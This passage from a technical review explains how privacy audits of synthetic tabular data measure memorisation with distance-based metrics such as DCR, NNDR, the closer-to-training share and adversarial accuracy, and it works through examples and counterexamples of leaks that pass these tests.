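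Whether Y counts as memorised depends on patient E. Because E stayed 102 days, a difference of three days is only 3% of the range. If the auditor caps all stays at 12 days before scaling, a common way to deal with outliers, the range falls to 10 days and the distance from Y to D rises to (3/10) / 3 = 0.10. C is then the nearest record at 0.04, the NNDR is 0.40, and Y no longer counts as memorised.

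A third auditor might group ages into ten-year bands and stays into "up to a week" and "longer", then count the columns that differ. Y falls into the same group as C on all three columns, so it counts as an exact match.

| | Gower | Gower, stays capped | Differing columns after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest record to Y | D | C | C |
| NNDR of Y | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Does Y count as memorised? | Yes | No | Yes |
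| Mean DCR | 0.057 | 0.147 | 0.67 columns |
| IMS | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Memorisation ratio | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

All three columns describe the same synthetic table, so capping the stays multiplied the mean DCR by 2.6 without making anybody safer. All three calculations are correct, but they differ in whether a difference of three days in hospital counts for more than a difference of six years in age. The right weighting depends on what somebody trying to recognise a patient would know. An auditor who tries several scalings and reports only the most favourable one can make a table look safer than it is, so auditors should choose the scaling before they see the results.

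### How much each column counts

The usual distances for mixed tables differ mainly in how much weight they give to each column. For a table with k columns:

| Distance | Most that a numerical column can add | What a category mismatch adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gower | 1/k | 1/k |
| Hamming on binned data | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean block plus mismatches | 1/k for all numerical columns together | 1/k |
| Euclidean on standardised columns | No limit | Depends on the encoding |
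| Learned embedding | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |

Gower's distance limits every column to the same maximum contribution, but two different categories always add that maximum, whereas two people rarely differ by a numerical column's full range. In the example, a different diagnosis counts as much as a 50-year difference in age. One extreme value can also make a numerical column almost irrelevant by stretching its range, as E's long stay did.

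Hamming distance is the number of columns in which two rows differ, so numerical columns need binning first. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, use quantile bins, which contain roughly equal numbers of people. They take the bin edges from the training table alone and apply them to the other tables. One very long stay has little effect because it joins the top bin.

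This approach loses detail. With ten-year bands, ages 69 and 70 count as completely different, while 70 and 79 count as the same. Platzer and Reutterer also merge the rarest categories in columns that have too many, so a synthetic row that reveals one patient's unique diagnosis may match everyone else in the merged group in that column. Because distances are whole numbers, the one-third test is also crude. A synthetic row that differs from its nearest record in one column counts as memorised only if it differs from the second-nearest in at least four.

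Fang and colleagues combine a Euclidean distance for the numerical columns with a count of category mismatches:

d(s, x) = (1/k) · [norm(√Σ(s_i − x_i)²) + number of differing categories]

The sum runs over the numerical columns, and "norm" rescales the resulting distances so that the smallest among all pairs of rows is 0 and the largest is 1. In the Adult census table, the six numerical columns together can therefore add no more to the distance than marital status does alone. The formula does not scale each column before squaring, so a column in dollars will outweigh one in years unless the auditor scales them first.

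Devic and colleagues use plain Euclidean distance after standardising, which means subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. There is no limit on how much one column can add to the distance, and squaring the differences gives large ones extra weight. Categories must first be coded as numbers. If the auditor gives each category its own 0/1 column and standardises that too, rare categories get a very large weight. A diagnosis that 1% of patients have produces a column with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so patients with and without it differ by about ten standard deviations in that column. A synthetic row with this diagnosis will usually be nearest to a patient who shares it, even if little else matches. This makes the distance better for detecting a leaked rare value, but worse for detecting a row that copies everything except the rare value.

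With a learned embedding, a neural network determines how much each column counts towards the distance. In *Contrastive Learning-Based privacy metrics in Tabular Synthetic Datasets*, Plasencia Palacios, Saccani and colleagues (2025) make two partial copies of each record by hiding random columns, then train a network to match the copies. The network turns each record into a list of 10 to 30 numbers, and the distance between two records is the Euclidean distance between their lists. This avoids choosing a scale for each column by hand, but the distance doesn't show how much age or diagnosis contributed to it.

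The embedding also failed in one of the researchers' own tests, in which they deliberately overfitted a language-model generator by increasing amounts. The other metrics, including DCR on the ordinary columns, showed rising risk, but DCR in the embedded space showed no significant risk in a table of Texas hospital stays. Gower or Hamming distance is easier to defend in an audit that others must be able to check, provided the auditor looks at how much each column contributes.

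### From rows to people and from people to rows

DCR starts from a synthetic row and asks whether anyone in the training table is close to it. An auditor can also start from a training record x and look for the nearest synthetic row:

reverse DCR(x) = min d(x, s) over all synthetic rows s

The distance from synthetic to real records shows whether the release contains a row like a particular patient's. The simple membership attack also uses this distance. In *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026) compute Gower distances in this direction, then estimate how likely a person at a given distance is to have been in the training data.

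In the worked example, each patient's reverse distance is the smallest value in their column of the distance table under plain Gower scaling: 0.047 for A, 0 for B, 0.040 for C, 0.010 for D and 0.707 for E. Patient A is close to a synthetic row only because A resembles B, whose record row X copies. Patient E, whose record is the most unusual, is far from every synthetic row, which the three DCRs could not show.

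The number of copies also depends on whether one counts synthetic rows or training records. If 100 of 1,000 synthetic rows are copies, the IMS is 10% whether they repeat one patient or 100 different patients. Steier and colleagues define the exact match count as the number of training records that reappear, which would be 1 in the first case and 100 in the second. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry and Cyclic Denoising* (2026) notes that the memorisation ratio, like the IMS, does not measure how many distinct training samples the generator reached. An auditor can recover this information by counting copies per training record, as Fang and colleagues did for TabDDPM.

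Reverse distances from releases of different sizes are not comparable. Publishing ten times as many synthetic rows brings the nearest one closer to every person's record, including the records of people who were never in the training data, whereas the average DCR of a synthetic row stays about the same.

### Why a raw distance means little alone

Platzer and Reutterer measured mean DCR as the number of differing columns, out of 15, for several tables based on Adult. They compared the output of seven generators, one of them sold by Platzer's employer, with real records not used in training. They also made noisy copies of the training records, in which each value had a 40% chance of being replaced by the value from another record. The last column below is the average error in the joint frequencies of three columns at a time.

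| Table compared with the training records | Mean DCR | Error in three-column frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Synthpop | 2.14 | 1.9% |
| Unseen real people | 2.27 | 2.1% |
| Noisy copies of training records | 2.83 | 9.1% |
| CTGAN | 4.49 | 26.3% |
| Gaussian copula | 5.54 | 45.0% |

A larger mean DCR does not necessarily mean more privacy. The noisy copies have a larger mean DCR than the unseen people, even though each copy keeps about nine of its 15 values from one training record and the unseen people's records were not derived from the training table at all. The unseen people are close to the training table because many people in a census have similar ages, jobs and families, and a faithful generator's rows are close to real people for the same reason. The Gaussian copula got the highest mean DCR largely by generating combinations of values that real people seldom have.

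Devic and colleagues found the same pattern in vehicle insurance claims. They report the 5th percentile of DCR, the distance below which the closest 5% of synthetic rows fall. For fraudulent claims, it was 9.9 with CTGAN and 1.7 with SMOTE, a method that interpolates between real records. They also trained classifiers on the synthetic claims and tested them on real fraud. Fraud was hard to detect even with real training data, which gave an F1 score of 0.112, where 1 is perfect. Training on SMOTE's rows gave 0.113, while training on CTGAN's gave only 0.011. Devic and colleagues warn that high distances often mean a generator has drifted away from the real data.

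A given distance also means different things in different tables. In Platzer and Reutterer's 24-column credit-default data, unseen real records had a mean DCR of 8.66. Copies of training records with 30% of their values replaced had a mean of 5.41, almost the same as the Gaussian copula's mean on Adult. So a mean DCR of about 5.5 can come from lightly altered copies of real records or from a generator that has learned very little.

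### Comparison with random rows

SDMetrics tries to give the distance a scale by comparing it with random data. Its *DCRBaselineProtection* metric creates as many random rows as there are synthetic ones, drawing each value uniformly from the range of the real column. It computes DCR for both tables and reports

score = min(1, median DCR of synthetic rows / median DCR of random rows)

In the documentation's example, the medians are 0.124 and 0.210, which gives a score of 0.588. A score of 1 means that replacing the synthetic table with random data would not improve privacy. Comparing with random data corrects for some features of the table that are unrelated to copying. For instance, when a table has few columns, synthetic rows are close to real rows, but so are random rows.

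The correction works only if real records are distributed roughly like random rows. Suppose a dataset's only column is length of stay, and its 1,000 patients are spaced evenly between 0 and 100 days. A generator that has learned this pattern without copying anyone produces rows with a median DCR of 0.025 days. Random rows have the same median DCR, so the score is 1.

Now suppose 999 of the patients are spaced evenly between 0 and 10 days and one stayed 100 days. A generator that reproduces this distribution puts nearly all its rows between 0 and 10, with a median DCR of about 0.0025 days. But 90% of the random rows fall in the gap between 10 and 100, and the median DCR of all the random rows is about 20 days. The score drops to roughly 0.0001, close to the worst possible, although the generator has memorised nobody. Removing the long-stay patient would shrink the range to 10 days and return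 the score to 1.

Real tables often have this shape. In Adult, capital gains are zero for most people and reach about 100,000 for a few. Correlated columns have a similar effect, because random rows that combine values seldom found together, such as an age of 17 and a doctorate, are far from any real person. A low score may therefore reflect the structure of the data rather than copying. A high score does not prove that the data are safe, because a small minority of copies usually has little effect on the median. If a tenth of the rows were exact copies and the rest were random, the synthetic median would be about the 44th percentile of the random distances, and the score would usually stay fairly close to 1.

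The score is undefined when very few distinct rows are possible. Two yes/no columns, for example, allow only four combinations, so random rows will nearly always match a real one and their median DCR will be zero. SDMetrics recommends using a different metric in this case.

For a given real table, the random median is almost constant, so the score ranks generators by median DCR until it reaches its ceiling of 1. Like median DCR, it therefore favours inaccurate generators, and a table of pure noise scores about 1. SDMetrics recommends this baseline to auditors who have no holdout records. For those who do, its *DCROverfittingProtection* metric compares the synthetic rows' distances to training records with their distances to holdout records.

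## Comparing training records with held-out records

Holdout records provide a baseline for interpreting the distances between synthetic and real records. Suppose a hospital randomly divides its patients into two halves, fits the generator to one and holds out the other. A patient with a common profile will have near copies of her record in the synthetic table whichever half she is in. If synthetic rows are generally no closer to the training half than to the holdout half, their closeness to real records reflects patterns shared across the patient population.

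### The holdout as a control group

The random split makes the audit a randomised experiment, because the two groups differ only by chance and the generator is fitted to only one of them. If synthetic rows are closer to the training records than chance can explain, fitting the generator to those records must be the cause. This effect is close to the definition of memorisation, but it is measured across the whole group rather than for one patient.

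Like any DCR calculation, the audit needs only the finished tables. Platzer and Reutterer present this as an advantage over differential privacy, which an outsider can verify only by inspecting the code, and over attribute disclosure tests that require many rounds of synthesis.

The way records are split can bias the comparison. If a hospital trains on last year's patients and holds out this year's, a change in diagnostic coding between the years will bring synthetic rows closer to the training records even without copying. All of a patient's stays must go into the same table, because otherwise a copy of one stay may be just as close to the holdout as to the training data. The holdout must also play no part in choosing the generator's settings, since it would then have influenced the output.

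### The closer-to-training share

Platzer and Reutterer proposed a direct measure. For each synthetic row s, the auditor finds the nearest training record and the nearest holdout record, then computes

closer-to-training share = (1/m) · Σ c(s)

where m is the number of synthetic rows and c(s) is 1 if the training record is closer, 0 if the holdout record is closer and ½ if they are equally close. In the example worked by hand earlier, rows X, Y and Z were 0, 0.01 and 0.16 from their nearest training records. If their nearest holdout records were 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09 away, X and Y would be closer to the training data and Z to the holdout, so the share would be 2/3.

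SDMetrics converts the share into an overfitting score on which higher is better:

score = min(1, 2 · (1 − share))

The score is 1 when 50% or less of the synthetic rows are closer to the training data than to the validation data, and 0 when all of them are. The documentation describes a score of 0.5 as meaning that synthetic data is "50% more likely" to be closer to the training data. In its example, however, 75% of rows are closer to the training data and 25% are not, so a row is three times as likely to be closer to the training data as not.

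SDMetrics also treats ties differently, counting a tied row as not closer to the training data. Suppose that 45 of 100 synthetic rows are closer to a training record, 15 are closer to a holdout record and 40 are tied. If ties get half credit, the share closer to the training data is 65%, which is a clear warning. Under the SDMetrics rule the share is 45%, and the score is a perfect 1. Ties are rare when a table has many continuous columns but common when it has mostly categorical ones.

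### The share to expect by chance

The familiar benchmark of 50% applies only when the training and holdout tables are the same size. To see why, pool n training records and h holdout records and take any synthetic row. If the generator's output doesn't depend on how the split assigned the records, the record nearest to that row is no more likely than any other to have come from the training table. The probability that it did is therefore

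chance level = n / (n + h)

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Creation begins with understanding* to correct the shares for twelve datasets. Their Adult census table has 32,561 training records and 16,281 test records, so the chance level is 66.7%. For a table of credit-card defaults, with 27,000 training records and 3,000 test records, it is 90%. The Charité researchers' split gives a chance level of 80%.

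Readers who expect 50% by chance will misread shares published for unequal splits. A share of 75% would be 8 points above chance on Li and colleagues' Adult split, but 15 points below it on their default data. Steier and colleagues treat a share of 50% or less as the sign of a safe table, without mentioning the sizes of the training and held-out sets. By that rule, a generator that copied no records would fail on both datasets. The SDMetrics score has the same problem, so its documentation recommends a validation set about as large as the training set. The next table assumes no ties. Its third column shows the share if a tenth of the synthetic rows were exact copies of training records and the rest were at chance.

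| Training and holdout records | Chance level | Share with 10% copies | SDMetrics score without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes | 50% | 55% | 1.00 |
| Adult, as split by Li and colleagues | 66.7% | 70% | 0.67 |
| Charité, 80:20 | 80% | 82% | 0.40 |
| Credit-card default, 90:10 | 90% | 91% | 0.20 |

Li and colleagues subtract the chance level from the share and set negative results to zero. This removes the most obvious error, but the same amount of copying still produces an excess of 3.3 percentage points on Adult and only 1 point on the default data. A dataset with a small holdout therefore adds little to their average across datasets, however much the generator copied. Dividing the excess by (1 − chance level) would give 10% in every row of the table above.

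Ties complicate unequal splits further. Li and colleagues count only rows that are strictly closer to a training record, so ties lower the share and can take it below chance, where the corrected risk is zero. Counting each tie as half doesn't fully solve this. If ten real records are equally close to a synthetic row and the split is 90:10, the row's expected contribution is about 67% rather than 90%, because the ten usually include records from both tables. If the tables are the same size and each tie counts as half, the chance level is 50% however many ties there are.

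### Platzer and Reutterer's study

The study that introduced the share of synthetic records closer to training data than to held-out data used four public datasets: Adult (48,842 records), bank marketing (45,211), credit default (30,000) and online shoppers (12,330). The researchers split each dataset at random into equal training and held-out halves, fitted seven generators to the training half with their default settings, and drew 50,000 synthetic rows. They counted a synthetic record as half when it was equally close to both halves. Platzer, who co-wrote the study, is a co-founder of MOSTLY AI, a company in Vienna that sells one of the seven generators.

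Their noisy copies of the training records had between 10% and 90% of the values replaced. The table gives the closer-to-training shares.

| Rows compared with the two halves | Adult | Bank marketing | Credit default | Online shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen real records | 50.0% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 50.5% |
| Gaussian copula | 50.0% | 49.6% | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| CopulaGAN | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
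| CTGAN | 50.4% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 50.6% |
| TVAE | 49.9% | 51.3% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Gretel | 50.2% | 49.9% | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| MOSTLY AI | 50.6% | 50.7% | 51.1% | 50.9% |
| Synthpop | 58.0% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Real data, 10% of values replaced | 94.3% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| Real data, 40% replaced | 66.2% | 73.2% | 95.7% | 78.8% |
| Real data, 80% replaced | 50.3% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 51.9% |

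The altered copies are the best evidence for the measure, because the researchers knew how much of each training record they had kept. The share falls steadily as they replace more values. The Adult copies with 40% of their values replaced have a misleadingly large mean DCR, but their share of 66.2% shows that they came from the training half. In the credit data, which has 24 columns, the share is still 55% when only about five of the original values remain in each row.

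Synthpop stands out on all four datasets. On Adult, its rows differed from the nearest training record in 2.14 columns on average and from the nearest holdout record in 2.33. This fits the way its decision trees copy values from real records.

The results for CTGAN, TVAE and the Gaussian copula are weaker evidence than their shares suggest. On Adult, all three generators' rows lay farther from the training data than unseen people do, as the mean DCRs already showed for CTGAN and the copula. TVAE's mean was 3.89 columns, against 2.27 for unseen people. A row far from everybody is about as likely to have its nearest neighbour in the training half as in the held-out half, so even purely random rows would have a share of about 50%. The three shares show no general tendency for rows to lie closer to the training records, but the generators had learned the data badly at their default settings.

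Rows from MOSTLY AI's generator had a mean DCR of 2.34 on Adult, nearly that of holdout records, and their error in three-column frequencies was 2.4%, against 2.1% for real holdout data. Yet only 50.6% of the rows were closer to a training record than to a holdout record. This is the study's best evidence that a generator can be accurate without producing rows noticeably closer to its training records than to holdout records, though Platzer had a commercial interest in the result. The researchers published their data and a reference implementation of the metrics, so others can recompute the shares, but the generator was closed-source.

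### The sampling error of a share

If every synthetic row were an independent coin toss, the standard error of the share would be

√(p(1 − p) / m)

where p is the chance level. For 50,000 rows and p = 0.5, this is 0.22 percentage points, and 95% of shares from a generator that copied nobody would fall between 49.6% and 50.4%. CTGAN and TVAE are within that range on Adult, while synthpop is about 36 standard errors above 50%. MOSTLY AI's generator is slightly above the range on all four datasets, and Gretel's 52.4% on online shoppers is almost 11 standard errors too high. Platzer and Reutterer nevertheless describe the distances to the two halves as nearly identical for every generator except synthpop.

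The coin-toss figure is approximate because synthetic rows share neighbours. The online shoppers data has 12,330 real records across its two halves, so each is the nearest record to about four of the 50,000 synthetic rows on average. All the rows nearest to the same record get the same result. If rows came in groups of four that always agreed, there would be only 12,500 independent results and the standard error would double to 0.45 points. MOSTLY AI's 50.9% would then be unremarkable, but Gretel's 52.4% would still be well outside the range expected by chance. Generating more synthetic rows wouldn't solve this, because they would have the same real records as neighbours. Ties lower the standard error, since a tied row always contributes exactly one half.

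An auditor can estimate the error without assuming independence by pooling the real records, finding the one nearest to each synthetic row, and then shuffling the "training" and "holdout" labels a thousand times. After each shuffle, the auditor recomputes the share of synthetic rows whose nearest record is labelled "training". The spread of these shares measures how much the share varies when the labels are random.

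Small excesses are hard to interpret, even when they are statistically significant. The training half will differ from the holdout half by chance, for example by having slightly more nurses, and a generator that reproduces the training half's averages will tend to produce records closer to that half without copying anyone. Random variation can also hide a small leak. Fifty exact copies among 50,000 rows would raise the share of rows closer to the training half by only about 0.05 percentage points.

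### Two sets of distances to the training records

Other tests use the training table as the only reference. They measure the distance from each synthetic row and each holdout record to its nearest training record, then compare the two sets of distances. Because both sets are measured against the same table, an unequal split between training and holdout records doesn't shift the expected result, although a small holdout makes it noisier.

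The 5th-percentile test compares the closest rows in each set. A synthetic table passes if

5th percentile of synthetic-to-training distances ≥ 5th percentile of holdout-to-training distances

The test compares a low percentile of the synthetic records' distances to the training records with the same percentile of their distances to the held-out records. It uses the low end of each distribution because copies would appear there. A generator fails if the training value is smaller, so one with a training value of 0.03 and a held-out value of 0.02 passes. This rule makes no allowance for chance. If distances are continuous, a generator that reproduces the population perfectly will still fail about half the time, because the two percentiles differ only through sampling. An auditor therefore needs to add a margin or a confidence interval.

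Steier and colleagues describe similar comparisons for other metrics. For exact copies, a synthetic table passes if its identical match share is no larger than the share of holdout records that match a training record. For the NNDR, they calculate the synthetic rows' ratio against the training records and again against the holdout records, and treat a significantly higher training ratio as a sign of leakage. This must be the wrong way round, because copying training records pushes the training ratio towards zero.

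Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, use all the distances rather than one percentile. Let A be the distance from a random holdout record to the training table and B the distance from a random synthetic row. They estimate

Δ = Pr(B > A)

which should be about one half. A lower value means that synthetic rows tend to be closer to the training records than unseen people are. To test the difference, they count the pairs in which the synthetic distance is larger, call the count U, and compute

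Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1) / 12)

for m synthetic rows and, in this formula, n holdout records. With 1,000 of each and Δ = 0.45, U is 450,000 and Z is −3.9, which is strong evidence of copying. The formula assumes that no distances are tied, so tables compared by counting columns need a correction.

Copying in one part of the data can cancel out poor modelling in another. If half the synthetic rows are exact copies and half are farther from the training records than any real person, Δ is one half and Z is zero. The closer-to-training share would be about 75% if the training and held-out sets were the same size, because it would count all the copies and about half the distant rows. Platzer and Reutterer make this point in defence of their measure. A generator can't systematically produce rows closer to people who weren't in its training data, so distant rows can dilute the evidence of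 copying but can't reverse it.

Meehan and colleagues deal with cancellation by dividing the data into clusters and running the test in each. For a variational autoencoder trained on images of handwritten digits, Z was −8.54 in one region and +3.30 in another, so the generator was copying some digits and modelling others badly. Their summary statistic averages Z across the clusters, which can bring the cancellation back, so an auditor should also look at the individual clusters.

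In *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data*, Wang, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) divide a low percentile of the distances from training records to their nearest synthetic rows by the same percentile for held-out records. A ratio below 1 suggests copying. With 40,000 taxi trips for training and 20,000 held out, the raw 5th percentile was 0.118 for a Gaussian copula and 0.003 for TabDDPM, which made the copula look far safer. The ratios were 1.001 and 1.006, so neither generator's rows were closer to the training trips than to the held-out trips at that percentile.

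At much lower percentiles, the copula's ratio fell below 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the copula is vulnerable to membership inference, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The lowest 0.1% of the holdout distances comes from only 20 trips, so the ratio there can easily fall below 1 by chance.

### Adversarial accuracy and privacy loss

Yale, Dash and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Preserving Synthetic Health Data*, combine distances in both directions. Their nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy treats the comparison as a classifier that tries to tell real rows from synthetic ones. For a real table R and a synthetic table S of the same size,

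AA = ½ · [share of real records with d_RS > d_RR + share of synthetic rows with d_SR > d_SS]

Here d_RS is the distance from a real record to the nearest synthetic row, and d_RR is the distance from it to the nearest other real record. Similarly, d_SR is the distance from a synthetic row to the nearest real record, and d_SS is the distance from it to the nearest other synthetic row. If the tables are indistinguishable, a record's nearest neighbour is equally likely to be in either table, and AA is 0.5. AA is near 1 when the synthetic rows are far from the real records and near 0 when every real record has a synthetic copy.

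The auditor computes AA once against the training records and once against an equally large set of holdout records, and then subtracts:

privacy loss = test AA − training AA

Yale and colleagues tried six methods on MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 intensive-care patients:

| Method | Training AA | Test AA | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Multivariate normal distribution | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
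| Kernel density estimate, tuned | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Additive noise model, overfitted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Differential privacy on quasi-identifiers only | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Copy of the real data | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The researchers overfitted the additive noise model on purpose, and its privacy loss was as high as that of a plain copy. Differential privacy did poorly because it was applied to only a few columns. The other columns were unchanged, so each row remained close to its original.

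The subtraction matters because AA alone can be close to its ideal value even when every synthetic row is a copy. Suppose a generator outputs 50 of 1,000 training records, 20 times each. Most real records are then far from any synthetic row, so the first half of the formula is about 0.90. The second half is 0 because every synthetic row is an exact copy. The average is 0.45, close to the ideal. *Generating Synthetic Genotypes using Diffusion Models* (2024) warns of this kind of cancellation and therefore reports the two halves separately. The privacy loss would still show the copying in this example. Against holdout records the two halves would be about 0.95 and 1, so the test AA would be 0.98 and the privacy loss about 0.52.

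The genotype paper also subtracts in the opposite order, so copying gives a negative privacy loss. Anyone comparing figures from different papers has to check the sign. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (2026) uses the measure, subtracting in Yale and colleagues' order, to compare ways of generating rows with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables.

### Use and defence in 2025 and 2026

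MOSTLY AI has built the share into an open-source auditing library. In *Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data*, Sidorenko, Platzer and colleagues (2025) keep the half credit for ties but replace the count of differing columns with a new distance. They write each row as text, use a small language model to turn it into 384 numbers, and take the Euclidean distance between the rows' sets of numbers. The random-split argument holds for any distance chosen without regard to the split, so the benchmark is still 50%. The new distance can still make copying harder to detect, because the model's numbers may not place ages 34 and 35 closer together than 34 and 43.

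MOSTLY AI's *API Reference* states that the share should not be "significantly larger than 50%", but sets no threshold for significance. The library first samples the tables down to the same size, and the reference recommends an equal split for the best sensitivity. synthyverse, another evaluation library, also subsamples by default and repeats the calculation so that all the training and synthetic records contribute.

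Subsampling the training records to match the holdout restores the 50% benchmark, but makes copying much harder to detect when the holdout is small. With a 90:10 split, only one training record in nine remains after sampling, so most copies no longer have their source in the comparison. If a tenth of the synthetic rows were copies, the expected share of rows closer to the training data would be 50.6%. Repeating the subsampling would make the estimate more stable but would not raise its expected value. Keeping all the training records would give an expected share of 91%, against a chance level of 90%. For 50,000 synthetic rows, the first result is about 2.5 binomial standard errors above chance and the second about 7.5.

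An equal split would give 55%, more than 22 standard errors above chance, but the generator could then learn from only half the patients. Refitting it to all the patients after the audit would mean publishing the output of an unaudited generator. *Evaluate generator quality*, the guide to MOSTLY AI's commercial product, describes a 10% holdout. The product reports the average distances from synthetic rows to training records and to holdout records, for example 0.075 and 0.077. A gap this small is meaningful only if the two tables were the same size when the software measured the distances, because a larger table nearly always contains a closer neighbour.

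Sidorenko and Tiwald (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN*, defend distances as a simple, practical check that can detect overfitting. Both work for MOSTLY AI, and TabularARGN is the company's generator. For eleven datasets, they plotted the full distributions of synthetic-to-training and holdout-to-training distances side by side. On the smallest dataset, rows from TabDDPM, SMOTE and the diffusion model CDTD were considerably closer to the training records than holdout records were.

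They then measured the area between the two curves. If the area indicated closer synthetic rows for a dataset, they gave the generator the worst possible rank on every quality metric for that dataset. Under this rule, TabularARGN ranked first on five of seven metrics instead of two. The rule has no margin for sampling error, so a generator could lose its ranking by chance. The area also nearly equals the difference between the two mean distances, so distant rows can offset copies.

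When TabularARGN's developers tested generators on a table of loans, every generator, including their own, produced rows that were closer to the training records than the holdout records were. They traced the problem to a column of job titles with almost 5,000 different values in 10,000 rows. This probably happened because a synthetic row can only repeat titles from the training table, whereas many holdout records have titles that don't appear there. After the developers merged the rare titles, TabularARGN's rows were slightly farther from the training records than the holdout records were over much of the distribution.

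For the datasets in general, Sidorenko and Tiwald couldn't tell whether closer rows came from overfitting or from generators producing too many rows in crowded parts of the data. The closer-to-training share could help separate these explanations, because crowding brings synthetic rows closer to both training and holdout records.

Guides to auditing software can be less careful. Clearbox's *Privacy evaluation* treats a synthetic table as "sufficiently anonymized and safe from reidentification attacks" when its distances to training records and to holdout records have overlapping distributions. Sidorenko and Tiwald acknowledge that distances can miss subtler leaks, and they also ran membership inference attacks on their generator.

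## Leaks that pass a distance test

Distance tests can miss obvious leaks. A synthetic table can pass even if it contains near copies of hundreds of people's records, or a value that only one person in the original data has.

### Copies below the threshold

Suppose that a fraction c of the synthetic rows are copies of training records. Suppose also that the other rows are neutral, so that each is as likely to have its nearest neighbour in the holdout table as in a training table of the same size. Then

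closer-to-training share = c · 1 + (1 − c) · ½ = 0.5 + c/2

If 500 of 50,000 synthetic rows are copies of training records, the copied fraction c is 0.01, and the share of rows closer to the training data than to the holdout data is 50.5%. The SDMetrics overfitting score, 2 · (1 − share), is then 1 − c, or 0.99 out of 1. Up to 500 patients could still find their own records in the table.

A share of 50.5% is 2.2 standard errors above 50% if the rows are independent, but only 1.1 if shared neighbours double the standard error. An auditor who accepts anything within two standard errors of 50% could therefore miss about 450 copies if the rows are independent, or about 900 if the standard error is doubled.

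In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) measured this weakness on image generators, using the same share. They took 500 images from a generator that copied nothing and replaced some of them with near copies of training images. The share detected the copying reliably only when they had added 50 copies, a tenth of the sample. This roughly matches the formula, which predicts a share of 55% for 50 copies, or 2.2 standard errors above 50% for 500 images. For ten copies it predicts 51%, which is less than half a standard error above 50%.

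The share also doesn't show how many people the copies affect. Majhi and Bagchi made one set of images that copied 100 training images once each and another that copied five images twenty times each. The share was 59.2% for both sets.

The 5th-percentile test has a different weakness, because it ignores how small the distances below that percentile are. A release of 10,000 rows might contain 490 training records with the salary changed by one euro, so that none is an exact match. The 5th percentile is roughly the 500th-smallest distance, which is the tenth-smallest among the other 9,510 rows. If those rows lie far from real people, as they do when the generator is badly fitted, the release passes even though 4.9% of its rows are near-copies.

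With fewer copies, the other synthetic rows don't have to be as far from the training data for the generator to pass. If 2% of the rows are copies, the test in effect compares the 3.1st percentile of the remaining rows' distances with the 5th percentile of the holdout records' distances, so a generator could pass even if its other rows are only slightly less accurate than real data.

Lowering the percentile helps only up to a point. A 1st-percentile test would catch the 490 copies but could miss a leak of only 90, and its result would depend on fewer rows. Yao and colleagues tried every percentile from 0 to 10 on tables that a Bayesian network generated from the Adult dataset. Every table passed at every setting, including one from a network trained on a person whose membership an attack could infer with an AUC of 0.84.

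In a table with few, coarse columns, the test may be impossible to fail. If more than 5% of holdout records exactly match a training record, the 5th percentile of the holdout distances is zero. No distance is below zero, so even a copy of the whole training table passes. The identical match share would expose that copy, but not one with a single value changed in each row.

In tests that use all the distances, rows far from the training data can cancel out copies. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows that the test from Meehan and colleagues misses a generator that copies training points 40% of the time and otherwise produces badly fitted ones. The 5th-percentile test would have caught this generator, and the closer-to-training share would catch the 490 altered records, at 52.5%, nearly five standard errors above chance. Running several tests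 catches some leaks that one test would miss, but a release of 50,000 rows containing 50 copies could still pass all of them.

### Two counterexamples

Ganev and De Cristofaro constructed tables that each pass the 5th-percentile test on DCR, the same test on the nearest-neighbour distance ratio, and the comparison of identical match shares. They used 2,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, split equally between training and holdout. At the time, Ganev worked for Hazy, a company that sells synthetic data.

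In the first counterexample, the synthetic table is identical to the holdout table. Both tables are therefore equally distant from the training records, which is enough to pass the tests. The publisher could release the whole holdout table, which is half of the sensitive records, and still pass every metric.

The example shows that the tests don't check where a table came from. It doesn't show that they miss memorisation, because a generator fitted only to the training records could not have produced this table. A similar leak could happen in practice if somebody exported the wrong file or let the holdout records into the training data. It would be easy to detect, because the closer-to-training share would be about 0%, which is impossible by chance. But the SDMetrics score is a perfect 1 for any share below 50%, so an auditor has to look at the share itself and query values that are too low.

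In the second, more serious counterexample, the synthetic table contains all 108 outliers from the training data, each shifted slightly so that none matches exactly. It also contains 5,000 copies of the point (0, 0), five for each training record. The shifted outliers make up only 108 of the 5,108 rows (2.1%), so the 5th percentile of the nearest-neighbour distances is the distance from (0, 0) to its nearest training point.

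That distance doesn't have to be large. With 1,000 normally distributed training points, the closest 5% of holdout points lie within about 0.014 of a training point, and (0, 0) is farther than that from any training point about 90% of the time. So even a point in the most crowded part of the data is usually far enough from real records to hide the copied outliers.

*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has ten training points and ten holdout points, and the synthetic table consists of three shifted outliers and 70 copies of (0, 0). The outliers are 4.1% of the rows, and the table passes the distance test. With only 30 copies of (0, 0), they would be 9% and the table would fail, even though the three people behind the outliers are equally exposed in both tables.

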